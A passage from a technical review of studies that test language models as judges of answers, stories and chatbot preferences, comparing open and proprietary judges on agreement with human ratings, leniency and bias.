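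More recent studies give little reason to trust language models to judge stories. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a language-model judge graded human-written stories on 11 subjective qualities. Its Kendall correlation with human ratings was highest for elaboration, at 0.31, and was 0.01 for surprise. The better agreement on human-written text in JUDGE-BENCH therefore doesn't seem to extend to fiction.

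Proprietary models still seem to have an advantage over small open ones. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) compared three judges on 200 retold stories. Gemini 3 Flash had an average Spearman correlation of 0.44 with human ratings, slightly above the 0.40 for a typical human rater. Two open models with 8 and 14 billion parameters reached only 0.25 and 0.30, even though, unlike ordinary zero-shot judges, they were trained specifically for evaluation. The comparison includes no large open model, so it doesn't show how much of the gap is due to size.

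Stories are hard for models to judge even in pairs. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 2,480 pairs of stories from Reddit for which people's preferences were known. The best model without special training, the proprietary Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the preferred story 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models that Fein and colleagues trained on 43,827 other pairs reached 78%.

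Judges do much better when they can compare a text with a correct answer. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) gave 54 judges reference answers, and 36 of the judges had correlations of at least 0.80 with human ratings. Several open models were among the best.

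## Judging answers against a known correct answer

When a judge disagrees with people about a story, part of the reason may be that people disagree with one another. This matters much less for trivia questions with a list of accepted answers, so Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) used them in *Judging the Judges* to be able to attribute most disagreements to the judge.

The 400 test questions came from TriviaQA, a dataset built from quiz websites. Each question comes with several accepted answers. For example, the question about the first cricketer to score 10,000 Test runs has five versions of Sunil Gavaskar's name. Nine models answered every question: the base and chat-tuned versions of Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, both versions of Mistral 7B, and GPT-4 Turbo. Each judge saw the question, the accepted answers and a model's answer, and had to reply with the single word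 "correct" or "incorrect".

Three people judged 1,200 answers to measure human agreement. On average, each person agreed with the majority 98.5% of the time, which gives a Scott's pi of 0.96. This slightly overstates agreement, since each person's own vote counts towards the majority, but it was still very high. In the main experiment, one person judged each answer.

### Agreement on trivia answers

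The judges were 11 language models and two text-matching rules. Exact matching accepts an answer only if it is identical to one on the list of correct answers, ignoring capitalization. Substring matching accepts any answer that contains one on the list.

The table shows each judge's agreement with the human labels, measured by Scott's pi. The last column, calculated from the paper's table of scores, shows how many percentage points the judge's scores for the nine models were above or below the human scores on average.

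| Judge | Scott's pi | Average error in score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.88 | +2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 | +1.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.78 | +2.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.75 | +4.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.69 | +9.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.67 | +10.1 |
| Substring matching | 0.64 | −14.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.60 | +13.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.47 | +15.2 |
| Exact matching | 0.47 | −29.2 |
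| Gemma 2B | 0.26 | +2.1 |

The eleventh model, JudgeLM 7B, had extra training as a judge but scored only 0.66, about the same as Mistral 7B.

Llama 2 70B scored 0.06 lower in pi than Llama 2 13B, a gap that is unlikely to be chance. When Thakur and colleagues recalculated pi on random subsets of 300 questions, it varied by only about 0.01 for the 70B model and less for the 13B model. The subsets overlap heavily, so the true uncertainty is larger, but probably not large enough to explain the gap. On news summaries, the 70B model had been the best of the three sizes.

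Substring matching did better than three of the open models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B. It also takes almost no compute, so there would be little reason to use any of the three for this task.

The two best open judges were as good as GPT-4 Turbo, though all three fell well short of human agreement. The version of the model mattered as much as its size. Llama 3.1 8B did much better than Llama 3 8B and better than Llama 2 70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters.

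Percentage agreement would hide much of this variation. People marked 70% of the answers correct, so a judge that always replied "correct" would agree with them 70% of the time, although its pi would be −0.18. Llama 3 8B agreed with people on well over 80% of answers but raised the models' scores by 13 points on average. Average error can be misleading too. Gemma 2B's average error is small only because it marked some models far too high and others far too low.

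### Correct grades and correct rankings

A judge can give every model the wrong score and still rank them correctly, so Thakur and colleagues also compared each judge's ranking of the nine models with the human ranking. Substring matching had the highest Spearman correlation, at 0.99, while Llama 2 70B reached only 0.84.

These reported figures are noisy because each is an average over five random draws of six models. The last column below is calculated from the paper's scores for all nine models.

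| Judge | Rank correlation, as reported | Rank correlation, all nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Substring matching | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Exact matching | 0.67 | 0.78 |

According to that table, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B ranked the nine models in the same order, so the difference between their reported correlations must come from the random draws. Llama 2 70B also looks less bad when all nine models are included. It overrated Llama 2-Chat 13B by 18 points and GPT-4 Turbo by only 5, which moved Llama 2-Chat 13B from eighth place to sixth.

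Substring matching still comes first, with only one pair of neighbouring models in the wrong order, but its lead over the best language models is tiny. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B both ranked the chat-tuned Llama 2 70B above the base Llama 2 13B, while people put the 13B model ahead by half a percentage point, or two questions out of 400. A different set of questions could easily reverse the human order of those two models.

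Thakur and colleagues say that poor judges produced good rankings because their errors were consistent. This is only partly right for substring matching, which marked every model too low, but by amounts ranging from 10 to 22 points. The largest error was for GPT-4 Turbo, whose lead over the second-best model shrank from almost 8 points to 2. The ranking held up partly because the strongest models' true scores were far apart. Substring matching therefore seems good enough to rank models of very different ability on short factual questions, but it could easily misrank strong models with similar scores.

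A text rule such as exact matching can be badly wrong. It accepted only one of Llama 2-Chat 13B's 400 answers, while people accepted 226. Chat-tuned models tend to add extra words around an answer, and exact matching rejects any answer that has them. Exact matching ranked GPT-4 Turbo third.

### Leniency

Most of the language models gave higher scores than people did. To describe this tendency, Thakur and colleagues use a model with two parameters. They assume that a judge reaches the right verdict with probability $P_c$. Otherwise it guesses, and the guess is "correct" with probability $P_+$, whether or not the answer is right. The share of right answers that the judge approves, $a$, and the share of wrong answers that it approves, $b$, are then

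$$a = P_c + (1-P_c)P_+ \qquad\qquad b = (1-P_c)P_+$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $P_c = a-b$, so $P_+ = b/(1-P_c)$. We can calculate both by comparing the judge's verdicts with human ones. The last two columns below are calculated from the published estimates.

| Judge | $P_c$ | $P_+$ | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.74 | 0.87 | 97% | 23% |
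| Llama 2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | over 99% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 96% | 19% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 99% | 12% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 96% | 9% |

Llama 2 70B nearly always accepted an answer when it couldn't determine whether the answer was correct. It almost never rejected a correct answer but accepted a third of the incorrect ones, which explains why it did worse than the 13B model.

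Thakur and colleagues treat a $P_+$ well above 0.5 as a sign of leniency. A better threshold is the share of answers that are right, here about 0.70. A judge that guesses "correct" at that rate wrongly accepts as many answers as it wrongly rejects, so its guesses don't change the overall score. By this standard GPT-4 Turbo, at 0.69, isn't lenient. The Llama models in the table are lenient, but Llama 3 70B guesses so rarely that this has little effect on its scores.

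The estimates for some weaker judges are doubtful. The paper gives Llama 2 7B a $P_c$ of 0.63 and a $P_+$ of 0.75. A judge with those values would approve about 72% of the answers, but Llama 2 7B approved 85%. Its pi and average score together suggest that it accepted roughly half of the wrong answers, which would make it more lenient than Llama 2 70B.

Some of the judge models' apparent leniency arises because they and the human raters had different instructions. The raters were told to reject answers that were too vague, such as "December" when the accepted answer was "December 20". The models were prompted only to decide whether a response was correct, given the accepted answers. Thakur and colleagues sorted wrong answers by type and found that GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of those naming the wrong person or thing but only 34% of those that were too vague. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were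 97% and 23%. A model that accepts "Edward" for "Edward VI" may be applying a looser standard instead of guessing.

### Longer instructions and dummy answers

Thakur and colleagues compared two short prompts (about 45 and 58 tokens) with two longer ones that added guidelines (245 and 301 tokens). GPT-4 Turbo and the two 70B models from the Llama 3 family improved slightly as judges with the longer prompts. The other judges agreed less with people as the prompts got longer, perhaps because they couldn't follow so many instructions at once.

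However, the long prompts were also contradictory. One told the judge to rate an answer "True" or "False" and then to output only "correct" or "incorrect". The other also required one of those two words, but allowed "maybe correct" and "maybe incorrect" when in doubt. The contradictions may have hurt the weaker judges' performance more than the length did, so the experiment is only modest evidence against giving them detailed guidelines.

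Judges were also more likely to approve an answer when the matching entry came early in the list of accepted answers. When Thakur and colleagues shuffled the list, the larger models usually gave the same verdict, but most of the smaller ones were less consistent.

Thakur and colleagues also gave the judges dummy answers. Some consisted only of "Yes" or "Sure", which is wrong for every question, but Llama 2 70B approved a significant number of them. Thakur and colleagues suggest that an irrelevant answer may lead a judge to mistakenly evaluate one of the accepted answers instead, and so mark the dummy answer correct. Judges were better at rejecting a dummy answer that repeated the question. Several judges sometimes rejected an answer copied word for word from the accepted list, which substring matching would always accept.

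These failures matter most when the answers come from a weak or broken model. A model that replied "Sure" to everything might get a respectable score from Llama 2 70B, but would get close to zero from either text-matching rule.

### A larger test with longer answers

*Judge's Verdict*, from the chip company Nvidia, tested its 54 judges on 1,994 answers to questions more varied than trivia, including some about technical support and company documents. Three people graded each answer against a reference, giving 1 for a full answer, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for a failure. Each judge graded every answer with two prompts that presented the answer and the reference in different orders, and the study averaged the two grades.

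A judge passed the first test if its grades had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human grade. The second test used Cohen's kappa, which averaged 0.801 between two people. A judge passed this test if its kappa was no more than one standard deviation below that average.

| Judge | Correlation | Kappa | Passed both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.880 | 0.811 | yes |
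| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.879 | 0.813 | yes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.879 | 0.812 | yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.874 | 0.806 | yes |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.868 | 0.798 | yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.862 | 0.790 | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.847 | 0.768 | yes |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.818 | 0.749 | no |
| GPT-4o | 0.818 | 0.728 | no |
| GPT-5-chat | 0.809 | 0.720 | no |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.800 | 0.730 | no |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.731 | 0.626 | no |
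| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.020 | 0.005 | no |

Open models did at least as well as proprietary ones. Of the 43 open models, 22 passed both tests, as did five of the 11 proprietary models. The top models are nearly tied, since the standard error of a correlation near 0.88 with this many answers is about 0.005. Llama 3 70B's lead over GPT-5-chat is far too large to be due to chance, though the study doesn't explain why GPT-5-chat did so poorly.

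Among the Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models, the correlation rose with size from almost nothing at 1B to 0.868 at 70B, but was no higher at 405B. Larger models did not always correlate better, since Qwen3 4B had a higher correlation than both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B (0.795).

The pass mark for the kappa test is somewhat arbitrary. Qwen2.5 32B passed with a kappa of 0.753, while Mixtral 8x7B failed with 0.754. The standard scores behind the test also don't follow from the published formula, since Llama 3.1 70B's score is above zero even though its kappa is slightly below the human average. The kappas are more informative than the pass/fail results.

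Four judges, all open, agreed with people more than people agreed with one another, and their standard scores were high enough for the study to call them "super-consistent". The study suggests they might be more reliable than human raters or might be missing legitimate differences of interpretation. A simpler explanation is that people make occasional random mistakes, and a judge that makes fewer will agree with each person slightly more often than two people agree, even without special insight. The advantage is also tiny, at most 0.012 in kappa.

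The answers came from Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Nvidia's tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B, and Mixtral 8x22B. Any advantage this gave judges from the same families was probably small. The top two judges were a Llama and a Mixtral, but Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4.5 did about as well without having written any of the answers, and Llama 3.1 8B barely reached the correlation threshold even though the set included its own answers. The study doesn't report agreement separately for each answering model, which would have settled the question.

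### The value of a reference answer

Llama 3.1 8B's correlation of 0.80 here is far above the 0.29 that Bavaresco and colleagues found for it on SummEval. Much of the difference probably comes from the task, because a judge with a reference only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, not what makes a summary good.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested judges with and without the reference answer. On hard problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, a program that compares mathematical expressions supplied the true labels. DeepSeek V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, had a Scott's pi of 0.72 without the reference and 0.98 with it. Qwen3 with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the reference, which is higher than the score of DeepSeek V3, a model almost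 400 times as large, without it.

The results were similar on science and general-knowledge questions, where people supplied the labels. With the reference answer, small Qwen3 models came close to human agreement, and larger DeepSeek and Llama models reached it. Without the reference answer, even strong judges did much worse, and over 80% of their mistakes were accepting wrong answers. A judge that can't solve a problem struggles to reject a plausible but wrong solution. Thakur and colleagues found similar leniency, but with a different cause, because their judges could see the correct answers.

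Chandak and colleagues also tested Llama 2-Chat 7B and describe models of its generation as poor at matching answers. They argue that the method became reliable only with more recent models. The trivia results mostly support this, though Llama 3 70B was already good at matching answers in 2024.

The results apply only to questions with a single correct answer, so the method is of little use for summaries or translations. Finding such questions meant discarding more than half of the original set.

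*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on small models. It tested 16 open judges with up to 14 billion parameters, none of them trained for judging, on questions about mathematics, science and common sense. Each judge saw the question, the reference answer and another model's solution, then gave either a one-word verdict or a verdict after reasoning at length. The table shows how often the verdicts matched those of a program that checked the final answers, across 64,824 judgements in each case.

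| Judge | One-word verdict | Verdict after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.8% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 67.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 84.1% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 87.6% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 89.0% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 89.5% | 87.9% |

Most of the benefit of size comes below 4 billion parameters. Going from Qwen3 4B to 14B adds only about 2 points to the scores for one-word verdicts and almost nothing with reasoning. These percentages are not corrected for chance, and one of the two models that wrote the solutions was right about 95% of the time on school mathematics, so they are not comparable with the pi values for trivia. The program also makes some mistakes, which may lower the scores of the best judges.

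Laddha and colleagues also tried to make the judges lenient by telling them to give partial credit and forgive errors. For one-word verdicts, this lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 86.8% to 76.6%, but Qwen3 14B's by only 0.1 points. Small open judges therefore differ in how lenient a prompt can make them, and the better ones still keep to the reference.

The same 16 judges also graded SummEval's summaries, this time without a reference. Microsoft's Phi-4, the most accurate judge of answers, matched the program 89.6% of the time, but its Spearman correlation with human ratings on SummEval was only 0.52, though this was the highest of the 16. Judges that were better at checking answers also tended to agree more with people about summaries, with a correlation of 0.84 between the two abilities. Checking answers may therefore be a useful first test of an open judge, but passing it doesn't mean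 the judge can grade quality well.

### From leniency to strictness

Newer judges tend to be stricter than people, while Llama 2 tends to be more lenient. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a language-model judge with two human raters on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with official answers. The judge rejected an answer that people accepted in 10.8% of cases, and accepted one that they rejected in only 0.9%. Some of the answers the judge rejected were consistent with the official answer but less specific. Its 88.3% agreement with people works out to a Scott's pi of about 0.74, nearly the same as Llama 2 13B's on trivia.

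Judging can also be strict because the list of accepted answers is incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) asked people to look up the facts without seeing that list. Their agreement, a kappa of 0.74, was lower than in the trivia study, and a third person settled disagreements. By these labels, about 30% of the answers that the original dataset marks as incorrect were correct.

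All the language-model judges in this test used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a 2026 model. The table shows the average credit each method gave to wrong answers and withheld from correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | 0.010 | 0.821 |
| Substring matching | 0.058 | 0.284 |
| Judge with references, yes or no | 0.027 | 0.198 |
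| Judge with references, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 |
| Judge with references and retrieved evidence | 0.073 | 0.082 |

The yes/no judge was better than substring matching in both respects, but it still rejected about a fifth of the correct answers, mostly because they were missing from the list. The judge seems harsh only because people rated whether answers were factually correct rather than whether they matched the list. Many of its verdicts would have counted as right under the trivia study's standard.

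A better model can't fully solve this problem if it relies only on the references. Feng and colleagues' method, in the last row, accepts an answer that matches the references and otherwise checks it against passages from Wikipedia. It searches for passages using only the question, so a wrong answer can't influence the evidence. The method withheld less than half as much credit from correct answers as the yes/no judge did, but it gave more credit to wrong ones.

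## Preferences and rubric grades for chatbot answers

Most of what people ask a chatbot has no list of accepted answers. To test a judge on such answers, researchers usually have it choose the better of two and compare its choices with people's. They can also have it grade a single answer against a rubric that describes what earns each grade. Llama 2 does moderately well on ordinary pairs, but it scores below chance when the worse answer looks better.

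### MT-Bench and a small open judge

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known test of this kind. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, on subjects from creative writing to mathematics. Six chatbots answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs and voted for the better one or a tie. The paper also uses 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous chatbots the same question and vote on the answers.

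On the first questions, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures exclude ties, including cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict after the two answers swapped places, which removes over a third of the votes. With those votes included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and two people agreed with each other 63% of the time. Random voting would give 33%.

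GPT-4 seems to do better than a person partly because of how agreement is counted. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. A fairer ceiling is how often one person agrees with the majority, which is 90% when ties are excluded. GPT-4's agreement with people also depends heavily on the difficulty of the comparison, rising from about 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

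The open judge in the study was Vicuna 13B, the tuned version of the first Llama that also appeared in the dialogue survey. Zheng and colleagues tested its consistency by showing it pairs of similar GPT-3.5 answers in both orders. Vicuna gave the same verdict both times for only 11% to 16% of the pairs, depending on the prompt, compared with 65% for GPT-4 using the standard prompt. Between 23% and 79% of Vicuna's replies did not follow the required format. The paper doesn't report how often Vicuna agreed with people before it was trained as a judge, and such a figure would have meant little with so many unusable replies.

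Vicuna became a much better judge after Zheng and colleagues trained it on 20,000 Arena votes. Without ties, it agreed with Arena's voters 85.5% of the time, close to GPT-4's 87%. But GPT-3.5 also reached 83% on this measure, because leaving out ties removes many cases where a weak judge contradicts itself. With ties included, GPT-3.5 scored 54% and the trained Vicuna 57%, still clearly behind GPT-4's 64% even though Vicuna had learned from votes on the same website.

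### Llama 2-Chat, human preferences and GPT-4's grades

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, trained a judge from Llama 2-Chat and, for comparison, tested Llama 2-Chat without this training at all three sizes. They compared the judges' choices with MT-Bench's human votes, including ties, and with HHH Alignment's human labels, which mark the more helpful, honest or harmless answer in each of 221 pairs. The judges had no reference answers for these tests. The table shows how often they agreed with people.

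| Judge | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench votes |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0% | 34.3% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 72.9% | 51.8% |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 73.8% | 52.3% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 74.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.7% | 57.1% |
| GPT-4 | 88.7% | 63.9% |

All three sizes score well above chance, and size makes little difference on average. The 70B model leads the 7B by 1.4 points on HHH Alignment, but each figure has a standard error of about 3 points. Results vary more on individual qualities. Agreement with people on harmlessness rose from 81% at 7B to 90% at 70B, while the 13B model scored only 56% on honesty, not much better than guessing. Kim and colleagues suspect that the models did reasonably well without being trained as judges because Meta had already trained them with human feedback.

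For rubric grading, each judge received a question, an answer, a description of every grade from 1 to 5, and a reference answer that would deserve a 5. The standard here was GPT-4's grades instead of people's. These are the Pearson correlations on three sets of questions:

| Judge | Vicuna Bench | MT-Bench | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.175 | 0.132 | 0.271 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.211 | −0.020 | 0.265 |
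| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.376 | 0.226 | 0.336 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.270 | 0.275 | 0.422 |
| GPT-4, asked again | 0.925 | 0.952 | 0.835 |

Llama 2 70B does about as well as GPT-3.5, and the 13B model is no better than the 7B. Llama 2 did poorly here even with a reference answer, probably because a judge of open-ended answers still has to decide what the rubric means.

These correlations measure how closely a judge's grades follow GPT-4's, which is useful only if GPT-4 grades as people do. Kim and colleagues checked this on 45 answers, each with its own rubric. GPT-4's grades correlated with human grades at 0.88 and GPT-3.5's at 0.39. They did not test untrained Llama 2 against human grades. Its low agreement with GPT-4 probably means low agreement with people too, but that inference relies on a small sample that left out mathematics and programming. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval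 for GPT-3.5's correlation runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.6.

### When the worse answer looks better

Preference datasets often label one answer as better when neither is, and a judge that disagrees with such a label has not made a mistake. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the instruction was to write any question with a yes or no answer. One chatbot asked whether the user had eaten lunch and the other asked whether the user had attended the meeting. The dataset recorded the first as better.

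Zeng and colleagues built LLMBar to avoid such cases. It has 419 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't. They took 100 "natural" pairs from existing datasets and corrected them where necessary. In the other 319 pairs, called "adversarial", the wrong answer looks better. For example, one instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The right answer is just "96", while the wrong one explains the general formula in full sentences but never gives the number. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer with a plain prompt. The adversarial figures for the models are averages over four groups of pairs.

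| Judge | Natural pairs | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 77.0% | 32.6% |
| Falcon 180B, chat-tuned | 76.0% | 47.6% |
| ChatGPT | 79.0% | 32.0% |
| PaLM 2 | 82.0% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4 | 93.5% | 73.1% |
| Agreement between two experts | 90% | 95% |

Llama 2-Chat 70B chose the wrong answer in two-thirds of the adversarial pairs, more often than random guessing would have. The other open model, Falcon, was closer to 50% accuracy, mainly because its verdicts depended so much on which answer came first.

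ChatGPT's score is artificially low because Zeng and colleagues discarded candidate pairs that judges based on ChatGPT mostly got right. Llama 2 scored no higher, even though its own judgments were not used to filter the pairs. However, the filtering would also lower the score of a model that tends to make the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

The most successful prompt gave the judge rules that put following the instruction ahead of detail or helpfulness, and had it write its own criteria and its own answer first. This raised Llama 2's score on the adversarial pairs to 43.4%, still below chance, and GPT-4's to 82.8%. On a separate set of instructions that asked for an unhelpful answer, Llama 2 was right 5.9% of the time and GPT-4 97.5% when given the rules alone. Llama 2 seems to have judged whether an answer was generally helpful and largely ignored what the instruction asked for.

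### Larger and newer open models

*ReIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compares models of different sizes, which LLMBar does not. It tested 38 language models as judges on LLMBar, 200 pairs from MT-Bench, and 411 pairs of summaries written to meet a particular request. Each model judged every pair in both orders, and guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | LLMBar natural | MT-Bench | Summaries | LLMBar adversarial | Average |
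|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5 | 52.0 | 56.4 | 49.5 | 50.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 65.0 | 66.8 | 60.8 | 36.4 | 57.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 80.0 | 72.2 | 66.9 | 32.4 | 62.9 |
| Tulu 2 70B (based on Llama 2) | 86.5 | 74.5 | 64.7 | 58.0 | 70.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.0 | 72.5 | 66.5 | 50.9 | 67.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.5 | 82.2 | 79.4 | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 94.0 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 83.1 | 84.5 |
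| GPT-3.5 | 82.5 | 72.8 | 63.5 | 36.4 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5 | 79.8 | 81.3 | 84.5 | 85.7 |

The Llama 2 models are probably the chat-tuned versions. With the same prompt, Llama 2-Chat 70B scored 80.5% on the natural pairs in Zeng and colleagues' experiment and about 33% on the adversarial pairs, counting every pair equally.

Larger Llama 2 models do better on three of the datasets but worse on the adversarial pairs. The 7B model is close to guessing on almost everything, so it is no more likely to choose a wrong answer when that answer is polished. The larger models can recognise a polished answer but can't judge whether it follows the instruction.

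Llama 3.1 70B is the same size as the largest Llama 2 but scores 79.3% on the adversarial pairs, compared with 32.4%, so the improvement didn't require more parameters. Tulu 2 70B, which has the same base model as Llama 2-Chat 70B but different instruction training, closes more than half of that gap. The 7B and 13B versions of Tulu 2 average only about a point more than Llama 2 at the same size, so better instruction training seems to need a capable base model to make much difference.

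Size made much more difference in Liu and colleagues' experiment than in Kim and colleagues', where the 7B model was nearly as good as the 70B. One possible reason is that Liu and colleagues showed the model both answers at once and asked it to choose, which makes position bias a problem for small models. Kim and colleagues describe grading each answer independently and then comparing the grades.

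By late 2024, the best open judges had almost caught up with the best proprietary ones on these datasets. Llama 3.1 405B was about one point behind GPT-4o, and the 70B version about three. Both were far ahead of GPT-3.5, which was level with Llama 2 70B. This fits *Judge's Verdict*, where open models did at least as well as proprietary ones at grading answers against a reference.

The choice of prompt affected accuracy less than the choice of model. Liu and colleagues tried 15 judging procedures with 25 open models, including debates between several copies of a model and majority votes over several replies. The best procedure raised average accuracy by only 1.7 points over the simple prompt, and asking models to reason first lowered accuracy slightly. The models' ranking with the simple prompt had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with their ranking averaged over all the procedures. When Leiter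 and Eger had models grade summaries, however, changing the answer format changed the models' ranking considerably. A choice between two answers leaves less room for format effects than a grade on an unfamiliar scale.

Llama 2 7B gained nine points on average with the best procedure for each dataset. That gain is partly luck, since Liu and colleagues picked the procedures after seeing the results, and the model still scored below 60%.

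### What extra training adds

Kim and colleagues trained Llama 2-Chat as a judge, called Prometheus, instead of using it zero-shot. GPT-4 wrote the training data, which consisted of 100,000 answers with comments and grades for 1,000 rubrics. Training raised the 13B model's agreement with people by about five points on both sets of preferences. On MT-Bench's questions, it raised the correlation with GPT-4's grades from −0.02 to 0.47. On the 45 answers that people graded, Prometheus did as well as GPT-4, with a correlation of 0.90 with the human grades.

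The training data affected how often the model agreed with people. When Kim and colleagues trained the same 13B model on only 12 general rubrics, its agreement on HHH Alignment fell from 74% to 67%.

Later tests suggest that tuned judges generalise less well than GPT-4. On LLMBar, Prometheus 13B scored 68.0% on the natural pairs and 47.7% on the adversarial ones. Adding a reference answer written by GPT-4 raised these scores to 73.5% and 59.7%, still far below GPT-4's. In ReIFE, its successor Prometheus 2 averaged 65.2%, while Mixtral 8x7B, the general model it was trained from, averaged 70.3%. Training improved the model's scores on the natural pairs and on MT-Bench, but lowered its score on the adversarial pairs from 58.9% to 37.3%.

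This is not true of OffsetBias, a version of Llama 3 8B trained on data designed to counter judges' biases. It averaged 80.7% in the same tests, compared with 62.1% for the untuned model. On the adversarial pairs, it scored 79.9%, up from 43.6%. A small open judge can therefore learn to ignore polish if its training data target that weakness.

### What a preference measures

People may prefer one answer to another for its accuracy, clarity, length or neat layout, but their vote doesn't record the reason. A judge can agree with the vote by recognising any of these qualities, so agreement alone doesn't show that it understood the content. Llama 2 70B matched people on 72% of the MT-Bench pairs in ReIFE but on only 32% of the adversarial pairs, where the answer that looks better has worse content. At least some of its agreement on ordinary pairs therefore probably comes from appearance.

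Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of length directly. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the new version before the original list. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did in two. The test included no open model, but LLMBar gives good reason to expect that Llama 2 would also have failed.

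Human votes may contain the same bias. Zeng and colleagues tested a reward model, a model trained on human votes to predict which answer people will prefer. It chose correctly on 70% of LLMBar's natural pairs but only 38% of the adversarial ones. Experts who knew to look for whether an answer followed the instruction agreed on 95% of the adversarial pairs they checked. People can separate content from appearance when they take care, but a model trained on quick votes doesn't necessarily learn to do so. Newer reward models do much better, and the best one in ReIFE chose correctly on 84.6% of the adversarial pairs.

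*JudgeBench* (2024) tests judges on correctness instead of preferences. It has 350 pairs of answers to hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and only one answer in each pair is objectively correct. GPT-4o chose the correct answer only 56.6% of the time, even when prompted to write its own answer first. According to a survey, *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), reward models reached 59% to 64%, and extra training improved Llama 3.1 8B by 14%.

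GPT-4o is now an old model, so its score is weak evidence about current judges. But the same model family came first in ReIFE with 85.7%, so success on one kind of pair only weakly predicts success on another.

### Ranking chatbots with open judges

Developers mostly use preference judges to rank chatbots. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested five newer open judges on this task: DeepSeek V3, two sizes of Qwen3, and two sizes of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. They used answers from 22 chatbots to 750 requests. To save computation, benchmarks often compare every chatbot with a single one, called the anchor. The team therefore tried each of the 22 as the anchor and compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's human ranking.

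With DeepSeek V3 as the judge, the Kendall correlation with the human ranking averaged 0.48. If there are no ties, this means the judge ordered about 74% of chatbot pairs the same way people did. The correlation ranged from 0.32 to 0.58 depending on the anchor. The worst anchor was OpenAI's o3, the strongest chatbot in the set. It beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 requests, and those comparisons don't help rank the others.

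However, the anchor was not the main source of disagreement with people, because the rankings had an average correlation of 0.90 with the one DeepSeek V3 produced when it compared every possible pair. DeepSeek V3 may judge answers by different criteria from Arena's voters, or different chatbots may do well on the voters' own questions than on the 750 requests.

All five judges were open, so the results don't show whether a proprietary judge would match people better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the choice of anchor affected the ranking about as much as the choice of judge, so a comparison of open and proprietary judges that uses only one anchor could easily be misleading.

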